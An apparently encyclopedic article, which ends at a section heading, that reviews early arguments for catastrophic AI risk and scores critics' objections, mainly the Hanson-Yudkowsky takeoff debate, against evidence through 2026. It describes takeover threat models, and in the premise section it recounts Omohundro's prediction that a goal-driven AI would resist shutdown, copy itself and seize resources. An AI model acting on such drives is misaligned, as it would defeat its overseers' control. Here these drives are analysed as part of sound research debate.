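# Critiques of AI risk arguments that were dismissed and later vindicated in part

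## The early argument for AI risk and what counts as vindication

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence far more capable than people will kill them or permanently take control of their future. The statistician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in 1965, arguing that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Very few people developed the detailed case for worry a generation later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described at near-book length how one might build a superintelligence with goals that are good for humanity. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added an account of how goal-seeking machines would behave,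 and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the main claims more carefully in papers and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The early argument for AI risk drew objections from the start, some from outsiders and some from people on the same mailing lists as its proponents. The proponents downvoted some objections, left others unanswered and declared others already dealt with. Years later, parts of several of those objections were commonly accepted in the same circles. Identifying those parts and judging how much credit the critics deserve requires an exact statement of the early argument and a fixed rule for scoring it.

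*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) reported the view of Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that very little had been written on catastrophic AI accidents apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Hardly any sceptical experts had written a point-by-point account of where the argument for AI risk failed. By then, the argument had already influenced how millions of dollars were spent and what careers many people chose.

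### The argument in five premises

The early argument for AI risk has no single canonical text. The closest to an official list of its claims is MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), and Yudkowsky gave a similar list the same year in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Together with the older texts, these lists yield four premises and a practical conclusion. The conclusion is numbered along with the premises because critics attacked it as a premise in its own right.

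| No. | Premise | Objections to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takeoff may be sudden and local: an AI may go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very fast, inside one project. | Objections to a sudden, local takeoff |
| 2 | Intelligence and goals can vary independently: a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. | Objections to the superintelligence that takes its orders literally |
| 3 | Human values are hard to specify, and a goal that captures most of them may still produce a worthless future. | Objections to the superintelligence that takes its orders literally |
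| 4 | A capable agent pursues its goal consistently, and seeks resources and survival as means to it. | Objections to the single-minded agent |
| 5 | So someone must solve the problem before such a system exists. | Objections to building Friendly AI and to backing AI companies |

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished two cautious assumptions about how long it would last. A cautious futurist would assume months or years, while a cautious designer of safe AI should assume "weeks or hours to superintelligence" and that nobody can shut down a faulty first version. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where you forecast revenue from half the expected traffic but engineer the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

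But he also called an ultrarapid takeoff "actually the most likely scenario", and he treated a single "seed" AI, one that improves itself, as the default. He later called this scenario "foom", meaning a takeoff within weeks or hours, inside one AI project, driven by the AI's improvements to itself. This is a forecast, so events can count for or against it. If he had assumed a fast takeoff only as a safety margin, a slow one would not count against him.

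The reason to expect such speed is a feedback loop, and Yudkowsky gave a deliberately naive version of it in 2013. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and now run on those computers themselves. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on. The total converges on 36 months, at which point the speed is infinite. In continuous form, let *s* be the time that the researchers experience and let speed grow as e^s. Since *s* now accumulates at the speed of the machines, ds/dt = e^s. The solution, s = −ln(c − t), goes to infinity at the finite time *c*.

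Yudkowsky's point was that research should go much faster once its products speed up the researchers, unless chips happen to become much harder to design at exactly that moment. This is a weaker claim than the number, which he did not ask anyone to believe. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) had already raised the opposing consideration that people find the easiest improvements first and returns then diminish. They called the rate of improvement hard to estimate but gave reasons to expect a high one. One was that by the time somebody wrote the decisive software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

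The claim that intelligence and goals are independent is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name Bostrom gave it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He claimed that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky's favourite argument for the thesis was that if a program can work out how many paperclips each action leads to, then connecting its answers to a set of motors creates an agent that seeks paperclips.

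In a footnote, Bostrom restricted the thesis to what is logically possible and said that it implies nothing about how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. In his conclusion, he added that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is a separate claim about engineering, and it is much more likely to be wrong.

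MIRI made two claims about human values. The first was that they are complex in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given description, so no short formula yields everything people care about. The second was that they are fragile, so getting most of them right may not be enough. Dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90 percent like the person you wanted, and a species that shared every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend its future replaying one perfect experience. MIRI therefore warned that a machine with the goal "make people happy" would stimulate the pleasure centres in their brains.

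In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested an AI that learns human values by looking at people, asking them questions and scanning their brains, so it would be unfair to read the early argument as a prediction that programmers would have to type out a list of values. Value specification, the problem of stating what humans want in a form that a machine can safely pursue, therefore covers at least two difficulties: getting a machine to know what people want, and getting it to act on that knowledge. People disagree about which of the two the early texts meant.

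The premise about agents owes most to Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) asked his audience to imagine a robot that plays chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so by its own measure being off is about the worst outcome. He predicted that, unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a docile machine is evidence against him only if nobody worked to make it docile.

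Omohundro used economics to explain why a machine would be so consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and petrol without ending up better off. According to a theorem of von Neumann and his successors, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must behave as if it maximised expected utility, which means scoring each outcome, weighting the score by the outcome's probability and picking the action with the highest total. Market competition and natural selection penalise only the weaknesses that somebody has already found, but Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect its own code would look for all of its weaknesses and repair those that are easy to repair. The result would be a coherent optimiser, an agent whose actions all serve one consistent ranking of outcomes.

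Bostrom only partly agreed with him. He pointed out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and may save effort. But he kept instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones. He listed five: survival, keeping its present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Giving the agent a modest goal does not necessarily prevent this. An expected-utility maximiser told to make 32 paperclips could make them, check them, and keep gathering resources to check again, as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. The early camp therefore held two separable claims, that machines will become consistent and that goal-seeking machines will gather resources, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

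The conclusion of the early argument is that there is one chance to build a superintelligence safely. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, first published in 2003, Bostrom (2006) reasoned that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations at the outset. Yudkowsky had put it as "Get it right the first time". MIRI drew two instructions from this: researchers should begin the foundational work as early as possible, and a project to build Friendly AI, the early name for a superintelligence with goals good for humanity, needed an advantage over sloppier competitors so that it would finish first. One can accept the need for early research and still think that racing is a terrible idea.

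This conclusion depends on the takeoff premise more than on any other. If worrying systems take years to become unstoppable, people can learn from the early failures. But a critic who is right to doubt a sudden takeoff still has an argument for AI risk to answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, rebuilt the case on six premises. He put less weight on a very rapid rise in capability and tried to avoid relying on the model of an agent that maximises utility. He estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. Some writers had complained that the argument for AI risk had drifted, but Carlsmith thought that its core had stayed fairly constant and did not regard a sudden takeoff as essential to it.

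None of the five premises includes a date. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within the next few decades. Objections about when advanced AI would arrive therefore affect how urgent the problem is, but not whether the premises are true.

### Where people judged the objections

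The earliest venue was SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in the early 2000s for people already comfortable with extreme ideas about the future. In November 2006, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began the blog Overcoming Bias, where he, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued about foom. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, a community forum that opened in 2009. The EA Forum followed in 2014, and most of its users belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

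Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grant-maker with close ties to that movement. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Unlike a forum, a funder shows its judgement of an objection through the work it funds and whether its staff reply.

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers vote posts and comments up or down. Karma is the running total of those votes for a post, comment or user, and it affects how many people see a text. SL4 was a mailing list without votes, so the only record of how readers received a message is the replies it received, if any. Readers can still vote on old posts, so the current score of a 2010 post combines votes from its first readers with votes cast a decade later. The score also doesn't show whether voters disliked the claim, the tone or the length.

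LessWrong users also differed in their opinions. In the discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant called the chapter's case for faster over slower takeoffs weak and explained why.

An objection counts as dismissed here if it met with any of three responses:

- Readers voted it down, leaving it with a negative score or one well below what similar posts received.
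- The people whose claim it criticised ignored it. This is the hardest to establish, since nobody replies to most of what strangers write about them. The evidence is better when the critic addressed an author by name in a place where that author was active.
- Someone on the criticised side answered it and set it aside, treating the matter as closed from then on.

An objection is not right just because it was dismissed. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he often met the objection that Friendly AI is impossible, because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint on it. He replied that being able to change its motives does not give an AI a motive to change them. For example, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. He conceded that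 a machine might alter itself by mistake, and sketched how formal proof might help with that problem. His reply still looks like a good answer to the claim that Friendly AI is flatly impossible. Many dismissed objections are like this one, so collecting only the vindicated ones would give a false picture of how the field treated its critics.

### How to score an objection

An objection is vindicated in part when later evidence bears out at least one distinct claim in it, or when people who had rejected such a claim concede it. One of Garfinkel's doubts, as Lempel and colleagues summarised it, was about why AI systems that can already recognise faces and fly helicopters would not come to understand human preferences. This objection contains at least three claims. The first is that training can produce behaviour that nobody is able to specify exactly. The second is that machines can learn human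 preferences in this way. The third, which is needed if the objection is meant to remove the danger and not just move it elsewhere, is that a machine that understands what people prefer will act accordingly. Each claim needs its own verdict, because machines could turn out to understand people very well and still not do as they wish. Each also needs a date, which for Garfinkel's version is July 2020 at the latest.

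With a claim isolated and dated, the test is to ask which side would have been more surprised by what followed.

Suppose a critic wrote in 2010 that when AI can first do most office work, at least three companies will have such systems within a year of one another, and gave this a probability of 60 percent. A defender of the early argument, who expects one project to run far ahead of the rest, gives her prediction a probability of 15 percent. If the prediction comes true, the result favours the critic's view by 4 to 1, because her view made it four times as probable (0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4). Someone who initially thought the defender's view four times as likely as the critic's should then rate them equally likely, since odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 4 are 1 to 1. If the prediction fails, the result favours the defender's view by roughly 2 to 1 (0.85 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 2.1).

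The 4 to 1 ratio applies to one claim. If the critic also correctly predicted, from the same assumption, that no company would keep its lead for long, it would be wrong to multiply again and get 16 to 1, because the two successes are largely the same evidence. When both sides gave an event the same probability, the outcome favors neither, even if one side later claims credit for it.

Defenders of the early argument have little reason to object to this method, since it is their own. In a note to his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky observed that strong evidence, properly understood, almost never appears on more than one side of a question. If a critic and a defender both say that recent AI systems strongly support their views, then probably either they are assessing different claims or one of them has misjudged what his own view predicted.

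Hardly anyone in these disputes wrote down a probability, so readers have to infer one from wording that varies in how much it commits the author to. Yudkowsky called an ultrarapid takeoff "the most likely scenario", which commits him to giving it a higher probability than any rival scenario. Bostrom's "in principle" commits him to almost nothing about the systems that companies will actually build, so a helpful chatbot does not undermine the orthogonality thesis, nor would a malicious one vindicate it. Inferring probabilities this way leaves room for bias, and a verdict is weak if it depends on whether the defender meant 15 percent or 40.

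Three questions need separate answers: whether the claim was true, whether the critic's reason for it was good, and whether the field came to accept it. If the critic in the earlier example expected the three companies because trade secrets leak, but the rivals actually caught up by buying the same chips, she was right for a bad reason, and her record gives little ground for trusting her next forecast. If the forum's regulars now take competition between several companies for granted, but learned this from the news and never went back to her post, they have accepted her claim without learning anything from her. A community may also accept a critic's view because it has become respectable, or because the people who disputed it have left, and evidence from the next few years may contradict it.

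People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Someone who reads a 2008 comment thread in 2026 will find the predictions that came true unusually perceptive, and will have trouble seeing how reasonable the others sounded at the time.

Recording the dates of an objection and of the verdict on it gives some protection against misjudging it. The first date shows what the objection's author and readers could have known, and the second shows how much evidence the judge had. Verdicts can change as well. Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent between April 2021 and May 2022. Some claims also can't be settled until the process they describe has finished. An obvious example is how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, where verdicts from 2022 and late 2026 are both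 interim.

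## Objections to a sudden, local takeoff

In late 2008 Robin Hanson argued against a sudden, local takeoff, or "foom", in posts on Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky answered him there. They debated again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. MIRI later published both debates, with some follow-up papers, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of more than 700 pages. Yudkowsky's dismissal was mild, since he heard Hanson out and answered him at length, but he kept his conclusion.

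Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster than it does now. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate and estimated that the economy would double about once a month. Yudkowsky thought that rate was much too slow for an AI that rewrites its own code, and much too fast if the next big invention were a series of pills that each added five IQ points.

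The word "foom" combines two disagreements, one about speed and one about locality. The first was over whether self-improvement would carry an AI far past human ability in weeks or in decades. The second was over whether a single project would get there alone or many projects would get there together. These are separate questions, because a fast takeoff could be spread over a dozen companies and a slow one could still end with one company in charge of everything.

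### Whether self-improvement explodes

A simple growth model makes the speed question precise. Let *I* be the capability of an AI that does its own research, and suppose that

dI/dt = k·I^r

where *k* sets the pace and *r* measures how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next one. Everything depends on whether *r* is below, equal to or above 1.

- If r < 1, progress gets relatively harder as it goes. Capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate, k·I^(r−1), falls. With r = ½, capability eventually grows like the square of time.
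- If r = 1, growth is exponential, with a doubling every (ln 2)/k for as long as the model holds.
- If r > 1, each doubling takes only 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Starting from I₀, capability goes to infinity at the finite time t* = I₀^(1−r) / ((r−1)k).

Yudkowsky's naive calculation from 2013, which reaches infinite speed after 36 months, is the case r = 2. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so by that date the model must have failed because something it leaves out (chips, electricity, time to run experiments) has become the limit.

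In 2008 Yudkowsky argued the point with a chain of such equations. Natural selection built brains, brains built up knowledge, and knowledge produced tools, but people never used those tools to redesign the brain. A self-improving AI would connect the end of this chain to its start by redesigning itself. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of collecting it. He expected a weak AI to run out of improvements, as Eurisko had, an early program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved some of its own rules of thumb. He expected a strong one to improve explosively. A soft takeoff, between these extremes, would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", which he thought very unlikely.

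In the simple model, the keyhole between a fizzle and an explosion is *r* = 1, but values near 1 also give fairly gradual growth. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With *r* = 2, the explosion is over in two years, and after six doublings the next one takes less than a week. With *r* = 1.2, the explosion takes nearly eight years, and it takes 29 doublings before the next one takes less than a week. With *r* = 0.9, which is technically a fizzle, the tenth doubling still takes less than two years. So "flatline or foom" follows only if *r* is well away from 1, and in 2008 nobody had measured it. Yudkowsky argued that *r* was not low, because natural selection, applying roughly constant pressure, had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step. But he also called all this "mere analogic reasoning".

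Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on a new, untested theory when the economics of innovation already had tested ones. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it keeps them all secret until it can suddenly take over the world. He then asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, is a near match from history. He understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and he assembled a skilled team to do it. In 1968 he stunned an audience of a thousand professionals by demonstrating hypertext and video conferencing, but within a few years he lost most of his funding and his team broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users,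 and that Engelbart's tools had not made his own team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart never had a closed loop of self-improvement, because a mouse does not change the brain of the person who designs the next mouse. Hanson wrote in a comment that he still did not see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

### Whether improvements spread

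A project can keep widening its lead over rivals only if they cannot copy what it learns. Suppose the leader improves by 10 percent a month and everyone else copies each advance three months later. The leader then stays 33 percent ahead. If copying is impossible, the gap grows without limit. Faster improvement also makes the lead larger. At 10 percent a day, the same three-month delay puts the leader ahead by more than 5,000 to 1.

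Hanson listed fifteen factors that make the best competitor more or less dominant. Information leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' inputs reduce its lead, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices increases it. He thought early life wiped out every rival form because no information leaked, and that farming and industry produced much less lopsided results because information about them spread. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, mainly how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement.

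Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AI projects would have anything to copy from each other. Yudkowsky looked at the AI conferences of the day, where every speaker had a different architecture, and found it hard to imagine any two of those systems trading what they had learned. He argued that even two AIs of the same design, if they had learned about apples separately, would hold their thoughts "in a different language". Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a wide variety of styles and then converge, as cars did after steam. He also found the lone-project story implausible. When Yudkowsky suggested that a clever enough AI could start from a few mail-order proteins, Hanson objected that a week-old machine would have to know enough to build, unnoticed, a small industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

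### Scoring the debate in 2023

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong author 1a3orn searched the book for predictions on which strong evidence had emerged in the following fifteen years. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by that evidence.

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about Cyc, Lenat's attempt to build intelligence by having people type in millions of facts as logical statements. Hanson thought that serious AI projects would want to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost nothing to import, because linking the token "Bob" to the token "engineer" does not give a program any knowledge of Bob. Modern language models do not need Cyc, and Hanson had partly conceded by 2011. Yudkowsky also did better at predicting which technology would come first. Hanson thought whole-brain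 emulations, meaning scanned human brains running on computers, were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI than after it. Emulations look as distant now as they did then, though 1a3orn counted this as a small win because both men had been so unsure about dates.

Hanson was right about shared architectures. The field settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. Transferring what one network has learned to another also turned out to be fairly easy. Engineers reuse a network's internal representations for other tasks, and can sometimes merge two image generators derived from the same model by averaging their weights. In 2023 people routinely made these transfers, though AIs did not make them on their own.

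He was also right that improvements to one AI would help others. Yudkowsky had expected self-improvements to "stay put", although he later noted that chess programs had gained from shared techniques. A better transformer helps with speech, text and images.

These two successes largely reflect one good assumption about standardisation, so Hanson should not get credit for them as independent successes. If everybody uses the same architecture, improvements to it would be expected to carry over.

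Yudkowsky fared worst on the question of computing power. He suspected that one could build a mind roughly as capable as a human's on a 2008 desktop computer, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this an eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it, but it was consistent with everything else he wrote about hardware. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. That is a good description of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the deep learning boom by training a much larger network on graphics chips. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used for machine-learning runs doubled about every six months. 1a3orn observed that even the frugal AI start-ups of 2023 needed a machine that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

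None of this refutes the claim that a 1996 desktop *could* run a mind if somebody brilliant enough programmed it. Yudkowsky has since said that researchers use so much computing power because of their cognitive limits. But as a forecast of what researchers would do, his view was badly wrong.

Other claims were harder to score. Hanson held that an AI would need the accumulated knowledge of human civilisation, while Yudkowsky held that a good enough architecture could do without much of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games, and Yudkowsky said this looked nothing like Hanson's hypothesis. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools. Later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 did need human data to get started, by 1a3orn's account, and GPT-4 learned from much of what people have written.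 How far this favours Hanson depends on whether general intelligence will come from systems like GPT-4 or systems like AlphaGo Zero, and 1a3orn was unsure which. Yudkowsky had also expected about ten deep insights, perhaps only one or two important ones, to separate the AI of 2011 from superhuman AI. Hanson expected a great many small ones, and 1a3orn thought recent progress looked much more like that.

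1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better" overall, but considered anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson defensible. 1a3orn had skimmed passages that seemed irrelevant, might have missed important statements, and was judging a handful of predictions whose weights are subjective. One LessWrong reader was more critical, suggesting that a prediction may have been astrology if people still argue over how it turned out after its date has passed.

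A more serious limit is that the review's scores cover only developments before any takeoff. By 2023, no AI had gone from human level to far beyond it, so the central prediction, foom, remained untested.

### How gradual takeoff became respectable

By the time of the review, many people who worried about AI risk had already stopped expecting the danger to come from a lone project in a basement. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made the influential case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expected one because he thought that before anyone builds an AI that does something very well, someone will build one that does it passably, and many people will pay to use it.

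Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's suggestion that the leap from chimpanzees to humans hints that intelligence might have a sudden threshold. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so that ability could appear abruptly when selection happened to reach it. AI companies, by contrast, select for useful ability at every step. Slow takeoff in this sense isn't reassuring, because AI would transform the world *earlier*, while the systems are still mediocre, and growth would still be faster than anything in history.

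In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel doubted the classic texts' arguments because they relied on a sudden jump but included little explanation of why one was likely, and even less of how the danger would look without it. In a 2022 EA Forum post about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, he criticized Yudkowsky's forecasting record, citing among other things his high confidence that AI progress would be sudden and local and would not need much computing power.

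Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff directly in late 2021. They struggled to find anything to bet on because both expected impressive AI in the years before superintelligence. They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores. Judged by who was less surprised, this favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1, and it is one of the few results in the dispute for which both sides had written down a probability. The result is modest evidence that progress can outrun smooth extrapolation. But two companies reached gold level within days of each other, which does not look much like a local takeoff.

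### The case that Hanson was not vindicated

Yudkowsky disputes the score against him. He thinks events have supported him more than Hanson, and that where his own view was wrong, it was too close to Hanson's. He has said that deep learning moved faster than the view he had been defending implied. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which 1a3orn quotes, he said that reality landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". As Yudkowsky remembers it, Hanson thought that an AI would need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky had argued that humans design cars without having evolved a car-design cortex, and that a sufficiently complex architecture would generalise in the same way. GPT-3 then generalised more than he had claimed, from a simpler design.

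Gwern Branwen, the essayist whose writing on the scaling hypothesis 1a3orn recommends to readers, also rejects the claim that Hanson was vindicated.

This criticism has some merit. Most people who read Hanson on the rarity of big architectural insights would not have expected a single network that can write code, translate poetry and pass law exams. His hopes for Cyc weaken his case further, since Cyc was a bet that people would have to supply the knowledge by hand. However, 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument that Yudkowsky remembered making. The closest match was a claim that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, which concerns the breadth of a system and leaves open how simple it is. Hanson had also written in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and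 computational resources". That describes large language models quite well, even if he was wrong about how they would acquire the content.

Yudkowsky's reply also concerns generality, while Hanson's disputed wins concern sharing and hardware. Even if Yudkowsky is right that AI became general sooner than Hanson expected, that doesn't make his predictions about sharing and hardware any more accurate.

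### What AI-driven research does to the score

Evidence that could reopen the question of speed arrived in 2026, when AI systems began to do a good deal of AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how much this was speeding up Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

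Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the labour. Capability depends on both training hardware and methods. If hardware growth hasn't sped up, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a labour speed-up of about twelve times.

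If that is even roughly right, Hanson's argument from Engelbart has lost most of its force. Hanson observed that Engelbart's team had wonderful tools but did not become radically productive at improving them, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. Anthropic's researchers appear to be a team with such tools that did become radically productive at improving them.

This still doesn't put *r* above 1. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of takeoff, split the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour yields more total research effort, and more effort yields better AI. He thought the first stage was much stronger than he had previously believed, but the second remained a problem. A doubling of progress without faster growth in hardware rules out the view that experiments were already the binding limit,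 but they could easily become the limit later. He concluded that it "could go either way" whether progress would keep accelerating with hardware held fixed, but that full automation of AI research would speed up progress by a factor of two or three even if the acceleration did not continue.

Others doubt that AI caused the speed-up at all. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) argued in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were not yet good enough to explain it. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 might be the same one-off gain arriving later. The research group Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. A one-off gain would raise the curve but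 not lead to explosive growth.

OpenAI's own records are mixed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days, but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours unaided, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) pointed to a chart in OpenAI's November data showing that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even as researchers' use of coding agents rose about 900 percent from July. This is roughly what one would expect if computing power were starting to limit experiments.

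The most dramatic curve comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

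The factor of seven is due in large part to slow progress in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI made its progress in later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubted it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gave a more mundane explanation for the break, in which OpenAI fixed two years of trouble with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used up spare computing power in a few larger runs. The broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported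 METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

gw's account deserves to be the default until someone rules it out, because it needs nothing new. If it is right, the break is a story about hardware and accumulated small improvements, and Hanson has no reason to mind it. If AI found the improvements, the curve is early evidence for the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described. Even then it shows a steep year. Neither a steep year nor a doubled pace at Anthropic resembles a takeoff in weeks or hours, and Christiano's gradual takeoff predicts both.

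The case that Hanson was right about computing power is weaker now than it was in 2023. Yudkowsky said he expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion, and there was no such explosion between 2012 and 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects published estimates that put gains in algorithmic efficiency at three to four times a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth in computing power that 1a3orn cited for the earlier period. According to Cotra, the acceleration in 2026 was in methods. If methods keep accelerating while hardware grows at its old pace, Yudkowsky will have been right about what followed, even though he was wrong about how the field would reach this point.

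Events through 2026 have not weakened the objection that AI projects share architectures and that improvements transfer between them. OpenAI led for a while after its speed-up, but nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI's loss curve with Anthropic's own, which also falls. Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable, so the two curves can't show who is ahead, but they do show two companies improving rather than a lone project in a basement.

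The redactions in METR's report are the best recent evidence on whether a takeoff would be local, and they give Hanson qualified support. Anthropic described them as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If one developer's improvements did not transfer to others, as Yudkowsky expected, Anthropic would have had no reason to remove it. But Hanson's forecast of a shared takeoff relied on leaks, and a company that prevents them makes its rivals take longer to catch up. The same delay gives the leader a larger lead if it is progressing twice as fast.

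## Objections to the superintelligence that takes its orders literally

In many of the best-known stories from the early argument for AI risk, programmers give a superintelligence a goal such as "make people happy", and it carries out the words in a way that horrifies them. The obvious objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted this. Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore both argued this at length, and people around MIRI considered the objection answered. People raised it again in 2023, when anyone could use a chatbot that usually did what its users meant.

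### Hibbard and the smiling faces

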